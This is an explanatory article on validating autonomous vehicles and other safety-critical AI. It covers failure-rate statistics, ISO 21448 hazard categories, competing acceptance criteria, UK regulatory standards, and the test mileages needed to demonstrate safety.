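# How Much Testing Is Enough for Safety-Critical AI and Autonomous Vehicles

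## Rare failures and what testing can show about them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Its developers test it before release to learn whether it is safe enough to use. If it fails often, they find out quickly, but a system that seldom fails is harder to judge. A self-driving car can run for months without harming anyone and still be more dangerous than the human drivers it would replace, because they also cover very long distances between serious crashes.

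Aviation faced this problem earlier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

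Somebody still has to decide when to stop testing. Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at the car-parts supplier Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that people at work often asked him how much testing a driverless function needed before release, and that his answer was "We simply don't know for sure".

The decision involves three questions that are easy to run together:

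- How safe does the system have to be? The answer is an acceptance criterion: the level of residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) that a company or regulator judges tolerable, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles.
- How much evidence would show that the system meets the criterion? The answer is a validation target, an amount of testing together with the result it must produce. Statistics can supply much of it once the criterion is fixed.
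- Where should the testing effort go? A budget spent on situations that arise every day is not available for those that arise once in a million miles.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the written account of what it must do. Validation checks whether the system is safe in real use. If the specification is defective, a system can pass verification and still be unsafe. The 2021 draft of the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) main standard on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of a vehicle that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification.

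The draft has separate phases for verification and validation. Verification includes technical reviews, tests of relevant scenarios and deliberately introducing conditions likely to cause trouble. Validation includes long-term vehicle tests and simulation. The final text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, has a single phase for both. Verification is also difficult because, as Burton notes in the University of York post, nobody has a detailed specification of correct driving behaviour under all possible conditions, so testers may lack a firm rule for deciding whether the car passed.

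### Failure rates and the conditions behind them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task. Some ADSs rely on a human ready to take over, but those in driverless cars do not. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a European Union law, ties each ADS to an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, except in snow.

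Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use "failure" for whatever event the assessor wants to count, which may be a death, a crash, a near miss or an intervention by a human driver. The European regulation uses the word more narrowly, for cases where a fault stops a component or system from doing what its designers intended. The wider sense is better for estimating risk, since a car with no broken part can still hit someone.

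A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. The right unit depends on the machine. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a rate of occurrence of failures for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when called upon, they prefer the probability of failure on demand. Flight-control computers are most likely to suffer a safety-related failure at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. For road vehicles, assessors can count failures per mile, per trip or per scenario.

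A scenario is a description of a traffic situation that testers can run as a test, including the starting state and the actions of other road users. A loose description, such as "another car overtakes, cuts in and brakes", covers many similar situations. Once testers fix the speeds, the gap and the strength of the braking, they have one concrete scenario that they can run and repeat.

The ODD determines which scenarios can arise, and the operational profile describes how often each one arises in real use. A failure rate has no meaning without an operational profile. Suppose an ADS fails once per 10 million miles in dry weather and once per 100,000 miles in heavy rain. In a city where it drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain, it fails about once per 5 million miles overall. In a city where it drives 10% of its miles in heavy rain, the same software fails about once per 920,000 miles. An assessor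 who applied the first city's test results to the second would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than five.

### What a run without failures shows

To get from test results to a failure rate, an assessor needs a model of how failures arise. The usual choice for rare events is the Poisson model, which also appears in an annex to ISO 21448. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list its assumptions: the expected number of failures grows in constant proportion to the distance driven, failures are independent of one another, and two practically never happen at once. If *r* is the failure rate per mile, the chance of driving *d* miles with no failure is

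P(no failure in *d* miles) = exp(−*r d*)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula comes from cutting the distance into very many short stretches, each with the same tiny chance of failure, and multiplying together the chances of getting through every one.

Suppose that the tolerable rate is one failure per million miles and that a system fails at exactly that rate. After one million miles, *r d* equals 1 and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the system has a 37% chance of having had no failures. That chance falls to 14% after two million miles and 5% after three million. One million miles without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a system is acceptable. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete three million miles without a failure. A test that requires three million failure-free miles therefore has a confidence level of 95%, which is one minus the chance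 that a system just failing the criterion would pass.

If no failure occurs in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The factor of three holds for any rate because exp(−3) is very nearly 0.05. For 99% confidence, the factor rises to about 4.6. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a given reaction, the reaction affects fewer than 1 patient in 500 at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a minimum sample of about 30 for the rule, along with two questions for anyone who reports zero events: how thoroughly did the researchers look for them, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? Both questions also apply to vehicles. For example, a fleet's clean record means little if its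 operator overlooks minor collisions.

A 95% confidence level means that a barely unacceptable system would pass the test about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system under test is safe, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who starts in complete ignorance. After a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). For this assessor, a car that has driven one million miles without failure has an even chance of completing another million, and one chance in ten of completing nine million more. Very low failure rates are therefore hard to demonstrate by testing alone, because a failure-free test gives this assessor even odds only over a further period as long as the test itself.

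All of these figures depend on a constant failure rate, but developers usually update an ADS during testing. Burton argues in the University of York post that the count must restart after every change to the function or its environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a possible reason to accept a constant rate as a first approximation. If safety subsystems that do not use machine learning keep the whole vehicle's failure rate far below that of its learned components, updates to those components may leave the overall rate almost unchanged. That is plausible for some designs, but the developer would have to show it for the particular vehicle. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because one snowstorm can cause trouble for a whole fleet at once. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can be wrong but still regard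 the model as a useful approximation.

### Known and unknown hazards

The Poisson formula counts failures regardless of cause, but engineers who want to prevent failures also have to classify the causes. ISO 21448 contains a widely used scheme for doing so. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously without such faults, for example because they misperceive their surroundings or make a decision that other road users do not expect. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from this source "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

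*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers two kinds of weakness: incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Either can have no effect until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, exposes it. For example, a camera that cannot cope with glare has a technical limitation, and a low sun straight ahead is a triggering condition. The result may be hazardous behaviour, which is anything the vehicle does that could lead to harm, such as braking without cause.

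ISO calls a scenario hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. Combined with whether the developers know about the scenario, this gives four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: identified situations that the system handles safely | Area 4: unidentified situations that the system would handle safely |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: identified situations that cause hazardous behaviour | Area 3: unidentified situations that would cause hazardous behaviour |

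Developers can study a known hazardous scenario (Area 2), estimate its risk, and change the system or narrow its ODD until the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot do this for unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3). When a test uncovers one, it moves to Area 2 and engineers can start work on it. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard as requiring explicit evaluation for the known scenarios and statistical testing for the unknown ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, but developers have to find out for themselves how many hazardous scenarios there are and how probable each one is.

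Shrinking Area 3 does not necessarily make a car much safer. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. Similarly, E. Adams of IBM found that many faults in large conventional software systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, and Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60%. On either figure, a team could remove many of these faults and barely change the failure rate.

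Testers cannot write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of. Driving under the operational profile partly solves this problem, because the vehicle meets known and unknown hazards in the proportions in which they occur in use. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the combined rate of failures from all these hazards, without anyone having to list them. The bound is only as reliable as the match between test conditions and actual use. If the vehicle is not tested in rain, for example, the result does not cover the hazards of rain.

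### Where the tests take place

Developers test autonomous vehicles in four main settings. In simulation, the driving software runs in a virtual world, where testers control every detail and can repeat a scenario exactly. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect real components, such as the vehicle's computer, to a simulated environment. On a proving ground, the complete vehicle drives on a closed track among mock-up cars and pedestrians. On public roads, it drives in real traffic, which testers cannot control or repeat.

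Burton, in the University of York post, considers simulation and component tests best for situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage. Road tests are more likely to reveal frequent problems and those that appear only when all the components work together. He argues that some testing with real vehicles will always be necessary. Simulation results are useful only if the simulator represents reality accurately, and tests built around known triggering conditions reveal little about unknown ones.

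Regulators also ask for a mixture of tests. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the European Commission regulation, approval may draw on all three but may not rest on simulation alone. The tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness are short. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes, which is long enough to show that the function works but far too short to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million miles. To assess rare failures, the authority depends largely on the manufacturer's own evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

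## Acceptance criteria: how safe the system has to be

Test results cannot show whether a system is safe enough until someone sets an acceptance criterion. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 30 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. By the rule of three, its rate of serious injuries is below one per 10 million miles at 95% confidence. That satisfies a criterion of one per 5 million miles but falls far short of demonstrating one per 50 million. Without a criterion, the operator could keep driving to lower the bound, but there would be no point at which the testing was enough.

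Under ISO 21448, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes it, developers identify and evaluate hazards, then specify acceptance criteria, which they later use to decide whether the estimated risk is reasonable. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a criterion does not prescribe any test method. Developers have to choose tests that could show the system meets it.

An annex to the standard works through an example for automatic emergency braking. The hazardous behaviour is braking without cause, which can lead to a rear-end collision. Such braking is acceptable only if it is no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. To find that frequency, developers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers covered 400 billion miles and had 500,000 such collisions, the result would be one per 800,000 miles, and a safety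 factor of two would tighten the criterion to one per 1.6 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues consider this criterion cautious because most needless braking does not end in a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that it is credited with preventing.

### Five ways to justify a number

The standard lists four rationales for choosing a criterion and permits others. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other, which Stellet and colleagues proposed. An imaginary fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in a city of one million people helps to compare these rationales. Each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year for ten years, so the fleet covers 50 million miles a year and 500 million over its life. Philip Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* uses a rough American figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human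 drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have about five fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime distance. For simplicity, the comparison below assumes one death in each.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British health and safety law. The operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent one death over the life of a 1,000-car fleet. At $5,000 a car, the sensor would cost $5 million, and the operator would almost certainly have to fit it. At $200,000 a car, it would cost $200 million, and the operator could reasonably refuse. ALARP does not set one acceptable rate of harm for every vehicle. A fleet much safer than human drivers would still fail if its operator had left out a cheap and effective safety measure.

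**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** limits the risk to each person. It starts from the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, the age group least likely to die. European railway engineers put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. If everyone in the city ran the same risk, MEM would allow the robotaxis to kill ten people a year, 20 times as many as human drivers would kill over the same 50 million miles. If robotaxis took over all the city's driving, say 10 billion miles a year, ten deaths a year would be one per billion miles, a tenth of the human rate. The limit per mile therefore gets stricter as the fleet drives more. Frequent passengers would reach the individual limit sooner than other residents.

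**GAMAB** (French for "overall at least as good"), also called GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. A new robotaxi might be compared with the city's ordinary taxis or with a robotaxi that regulators have already accepted. If the earlier robotaxi had one fatal crash per 400 million miles, the new one would have to at least match that rate, so the requirement becomes stricter as the technology improves. Because the comparison is of overall safety, a vehicle can be worse at handling one hazard if it makes up for this elsewhere.

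**Positive risk balance** requires the system to cause no more harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. For the imaginary fleet, that means at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The calculation must weigh the crashes automation prevents against any new ones it causes, for example by braking without reason.

Stellet and colleagues propose **effectively no fleet incidents**, which is much more demanding if read literally. The failure rate must be low enough that the whole fleet will probably never have the kind of incident in question. For a 90% chance of no fatal crash in 500 million miles, the Poisson formula gives a rate of about one per 4.7 billion miles, 47 times lower than the human rate. A fleet ten times larger would need a rate ten times lower.

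The choice of rationale can therefore determine whether a system counts as safe enough. A robotaxi with one fatal crash per 200 million miles has a positive risk balance, and while its fleet is small it also satisfies MEM on average. It fails GAMAB if a competitor is already at one per 400 million miles, and it falls far short of the criterion of effectively no fleet incidents. Judging it under ALARP would require knowing which further safety measures were available and what they cost.

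### Absence of unreasonable risk

The ISO standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and the five rationales are different ways of deciding when a risk is reasonable. In car regulation, "unreasonable risk" also has a narrower use, which Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026) takes from how safety recalls work. A regulator identifies a specific defect, such as brakes that fail or a robotaxi that drives into flood water, and the manufacturer fixes it. If a car model crashes more often than others but nobody can find a particular reason, the regulator has no defect on which to base a recall.

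In this narrower sense, absence of unreasonable risk does not guarantee a positive risk balance. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no identifiable defect, but the roads could become more dangerous because most drivers today are older and safer. Conversely, a fleet with an excellent crash record may have a serious defect that has not yet hurt anyone.

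According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), ISO 21448 requires evidence that residual risk is below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. If a developer knows that the car has trouble detecting wheelchair users at night, a low average risk is therefore not enough to meet the standard.

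### Which human driver?

Anyone who compares a robotaxi with human drivers has to choose which drivers to include. Koopman considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi, which has modern safety equipment and drives in easy conditions, to an average that includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and dangerous weather. Correcting for these differences can change the safety target a great deal. The figures below are invented to show the size of the effect.

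| Human benchmark | Fatal crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|
| Average driver, all roads | 10 |
| Average driver, only the streets the robotaxi uses | 8 |
| Sober and attentive driver, same streets | 4 |
| Sober and attentive driver in a new car, same streets | 3 |

The drop from 8 to 4 assumes that drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 55% of the fatal crashes. Everyone else then has 45% of the crashes in 90% of the miles, which is half the average rate. A robotaxi with five fatal crashes per billion miles would have half the average driver's rate, but its rate would be two-thirds higher than that of the sober driver in a new car. Whether it was "safer than a human" would therefore depend on which driver it was compared with. Some corrections make the target easier to meet, such as adjusting for busy city streets, which may have more minor collisions per mile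 than the national average.

Assessors also have to decide which crashes to count. Supporters of an at-fault count argue that a company should not be held responsible for crashes that other people cause. In his article on blame, Koopman objects that a robotaxi might brake harder than the drivers behind it expect and be hit from behind. Its passengers could be injured at twice the usual rate even if it had no at-fault crashes. He would divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so that a robotaxi in a three-vehicle crash with one death counts for a third of a death, whoever was to blame. The shares for all vehicles then add up to the total number of deaths. The same counting rule must apply to human drivers, since comparing a robotaxi's at-fault crashes with all human crashes would make the robotaxi look safer than it is.

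### "Careful and competent": the British standard

British law sets a benchmark above the average driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. The second aim amounts to a positive risk balance for the whole road network. Elsewhere the Act defines travelling "safely" only as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", so the required level of safety depends largely on the statement.

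The government published a draft in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It sets the minimum standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, which the department considers higher than average because average drivers include impaired, distracted and careless ones. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three possibilities:

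- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Respondents disagreed about which standard to choose, and the commissions left the decision to the minister. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In the 2025 call for evidence, some critics said this standard was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

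The draft addresses several of the benchmark problems. Vehicles should be compared with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances. In the invented table, that benchmark is four fatal crashes per billion miles. Vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

However, the draft contains no numerical target. The department doubts that early British deployments will be large enough to show statistically whether vehicles have met one. It also found local collision data unreliable in places, and noted that casualty figures arrive too late to inform an authorisation decision. Assessors would instead look at behaviour, such as vehicle control, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic rules. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe. This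 assumption is doubtful for rare failures, which such assessments could easily miss. It is also impossible to calculate a test mileage from a description of good driving.

The standard has not yet taken effect. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Both Houses of Parliament must now approve the statement, and ministers cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until it takes effect. Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of correspondence with a parliamentary committee gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

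Britain opened a separate permit route for driverless passenger services in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Its cars run under private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A driverless service in London would need consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) questions whether safety results from American cities will carry over to London's roads, a dispute about the same-streets benchmark.

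### Why a better average may not be enough

Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but argues that it leaves out much of what people mean by safety. In his thought experiment, autonomous cars replace every human driver in the United States overnight, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Although the risk balance is strongly positive, Koopman expects that the public would rightly reject the cars.

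He calls such patterns risk hot spots, meaning groups of incidents that share an identifiable feature. The feature may be a type of victim, a broken traffic law, a design weakness, or a failure to slow down near a playground. Some hot spots involve no injury at first. For example, a robotaxi that stops in its lane to reduce its own risk may block a fire engine, putting someone elsewhere at risk.

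A less extreme example concerns who gains and who loses. Suppose robotaxi passengers never die but the risk to pedestrians triples. With 7,522 American pedestrian deaths in 2022 as the starting point, about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year. If all other road deaths disappeared, the total would still fall by more than 40%, although people who could not afford a robotaxi would be in much greater danger. Giving pedestrian deaths extra weight in a single score would not solve the problem, in Koopman's view, because good results elsewhere could still outweigh them. He therefore proposes separate constraints, each with its own threshold:

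- no more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles
- defensive driving as good as that of a competent professional
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that would lead to a safety recall
- obedience to road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence
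- conformity with the industry's safety and security standards
- no increase in risk across the transport system, for example by drawing passengers away from safer public transport.

A vehicle has to meet all of these criteria. Once it does, Koopman sees no reason to delay deployment in pursuit of perfection. In this respect his approach is less demanding than ALARP, which still requires an operator to take any further reasonably practicable measures to reduce risk.

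The school-crossing example is persuasive partly because the remedy is obvious. A company would deserve blame, whatever its average safety record, if it could stop its cars running red lights near schools and did not. The example gives less guidance when nobody knows how to remove a hot spot and the only alternative is to keep human drivers, who in this case kill four times as many people. Koopman answers that deployment should begin with systems that meet the other constraints, even if they save somewhat fewer lives at first.

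Each constraint also needs its own evidence. Pedestrians account for a little under a fifth of American road deaths, so showing that their risk has not risen takes roughly five times as much driving as showing the same for all road deaths.

### The cost of waiting

If regulators keep a system off the roads when it is already safer than human drivers on average, people will die in crashes it would have prevented. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known attempt to estimate how many. It compares a policy that allows autonomous vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

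RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 futures that they examined:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

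In the early case, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Most of the benefit therefore comes later, when the cars are much safer and widely used. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them.

These results are conditional, not forecasts. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that users supply the main inputs: how fast people adopt the vehicles, how safe the vehicles are at first, how quickly they improve, whether existing vehicles can receive upgrades, and how much people drive. The most important assumption is that widespread use speeds up improvement. Waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if developers could make their vehicles much safer without widespread deployment, but Kalra and Groves considered such improvement implausible.

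Later experience gives some reason to doubt that judgement. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That puts Waymo in RAND's "nearly perfect" range, at least for this type of crash, after driving a tiny fraction of the three trillion or so miles that Americans drive each year. The research does not show that other companies could do the same, or that fatal crashes fell as much.

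RAND's analysis also counts total deaths, without regard to who dies or how. It therefore does not refute Koopman, who would not delay a vehicle that is already as safe as human drivers on average just to improve that average. It does help estimate how many additional deaths his other constraints might cause. If cars that were 10% safer covered 1% of American miles, they would prevent about 40 of the country's 40,000 annual road deaths. Delaying them a few months to stop them from passing school buses illegally would directly cause few additional deaths, but a 20-year delay in adopting and improving the technology could cause hundreds of thousands.

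Public reaction could reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, which would lead to the most deaths in the long run. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes a passage in which the report also favours a "middle ground". RAND's earlier commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), went further and raised the possibility of allowing cars slightly worse than human drivers if early use would improve them quickly. It also warned that manufacturers might stop at whatever level of safety the rules required.

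A threshold of 10% better than human drivers is also hard to verify. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling, before widespread use, whether a particular model had reached a given threshold. A small advantage also takes far more driving to demonstrate than a large one.

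## Validation targets: how much testing a safety claim requires

Developers turn an acceptance criterion into a validation target by working out how far the test vehicles must drive and how many failures they may have. ISO 21448 does not require a particular method, but an annex works through one for road testing. The best-known estimates of how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive use the same reasoning.

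### From an acceptable rate to a distance

Under the Poisson model, a system with failure rate *r* has a chance of exp(−*r d*) of driving *d* miles without a failure. Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate, and let α be the risk that developers will accept of passing a system that fails at exactly that rate. The test is long enough once exp(−*A d*) has fallen to α. Solving for the distance gives

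*d* = −ln(α) / *A*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the formula is the rule of three in another form. In the standard it appears with ln(1 − α), because α there stands for the confidence level.

The annex applies the formula to automatic emergency braking. If the system may brake without cause at most once per 1.6 million miles, as in the earlier calculation, the test cars must drive about 4.8 million miles without any needless braking. If the system brakes needlessly even once before then, it has failed. Depending on how serious the event was, the developers must then modify the system and start a new test, according to Betschinske and colleagues.

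They trace the formula to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on testing safety-critical software. Littlewood and Wright derived it differently, starting with an assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely. For that assessor, a passed test does mean a 95% probability that the rate is acceptable.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give 67% as the level in the standard's example and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. However, 99% requires 4.6 times the distance needed for 63%, and only about 4.2 times the distance needed for 67%. At 63% confidence, the braking test would take only 1.6 million miles, but a system that just missed the criterion would pass 37% of the time.

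The braking example treats every needless braking as a collision. The annex also shows how to relax this assumption by multiplying the rate of the hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the circumstances make harm possible, that nobody averts it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose the criterion is one injury per 100 million miles. Another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those, and 25% of the resulting collisions injure someone. With these invented figures, one needless braking in 200 causes an injury, so the system may brake needlessly once per 500,000 miles. The required failure-free distance falls from 300 million miles to 1.5 million.

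Lina Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center criticise this step in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Several behaviours can lead to the same harm, but the annex does not add up their contributions. In their example, sheets of ice fall from a truck and injure people in the automated car behind. The car may have followed too closely or chosen a poor evasive manoeuvre, and both possibilities together have to fit within one limit. The annex also treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, an ADS that prefers motorways will spend more time behind trucks. Developers who take such figures from human driving therefore need to show that they hold for their own vehicle, and the shorter distance does not account for this extra work.

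### Road deaths as the criterion

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show at 95% confidence that its vehicles' death rate is no higher.

A test plan can also allow some failures. With λ standing for *A d*, the number of failures expected at the limit, the chance of *k* or fewer failures is

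exp(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^*k*/*k*!)

The developers choose the distance that brings this chance down to α.

| Deaths allowed | λ at 95% confidence | Distance (million miles) | Highest passing rate (deaths per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 | 0.35 |

A fleet that passes with two deaths has an observed death rate only a third of the limit. The margin must be wide because a count of two could easily be luck. Developers must also fix the number of deaths allowed before the test begins, since extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass. They may have little use for the longer tests that allow deaths. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death would require a redesign, which could make the data already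 collected obsolete.

A local benchmark can give a similar distance. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) used New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which together drove about 941 million miles a year. In 2015 they had seven crashes involving death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least that safe would take 401 million miles without such a crash. The whole taxi fleet would drive that far in about five months, but no developer could put so many untested vehicles on the road. Koopman and Wagner called these test lengths optimistic.

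Seven crashes are also too few for a reliable benchmark. A city with a long-run average of anywhere from three to 14 crashes a year could plausibly have had seven in 2015. Given that uncertainty, the required distance could be anywhere from about 200 million to one billion miles.

### The chance that a safe system passes

The confidence level limits the consumer's risk, which is the risk of accepting a bad system. It does not limit the producer's risk, which is the risk of rejecting a good system that fails the test through bad luck. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses these standard terms.

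If a system's true failure rate is a fraction *f* of the limit, it will average 3*f* failures over the zero-failure distance instead of three. Its chance of having none is therefore exp(−3*f*), or 0.05 to the power *f*. The table gives this chance for three levels of safety, along with the chances for the longer tests.

| True safety of the system | No deaths in 275 million miles | At most one in 435 million | At most two in 578 million |
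|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as safe (*f* = 0.5) | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| Five times as safe (*f* = 0.2) | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| Ten times as safe (*f* = 0.1) | 74% | 92% | 97% |

A system twice as safe as required would fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be about 58 times as safe as required. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is unsafe.

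Demanding more confidence makes this worse. At 99%, the zero-failure distance grows to about 420 million miles, and a system twice as safe as the limit has only a 10% chance of passing. A regulator that raised the confidence level without allowing any failures would in effect require a much safer vehicle than its published criterion suggests. Allowing failures reduces the problem but requires more miles. To give the same system at least an 80% chance of passing, the plan would have to allow 12 deaths in about 1.8 billion miles.

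### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

The most widely cited mileage estimates come from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Google's autonomous fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and been in 11 crashes. Two involved injuries and none involved a death. In an earlier comparison with human drivers, there were too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated how many would be enough.

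The RAND report "Driving to Safety" assumes a test fleet of 100 vehicles, larger than any known at the time, driving 24 hours a day all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. The report then answers three questions, all at 95% confidence, about each of three 2013 benchmarks for human drivers: deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

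| Human benchmark (per 100 million miles) | How far without a failure, to show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark? | How far to estimate the rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark? | How far to show that vehicles 20% safer than the benchmark really are safer, with an 80% chance of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
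| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The failure-free distances come from the same calculation as in ISO 21448, except that Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial, which makes practically no difference at such low rates. They regarded these distances as a theoretical minimum because real vehicles will have failures.

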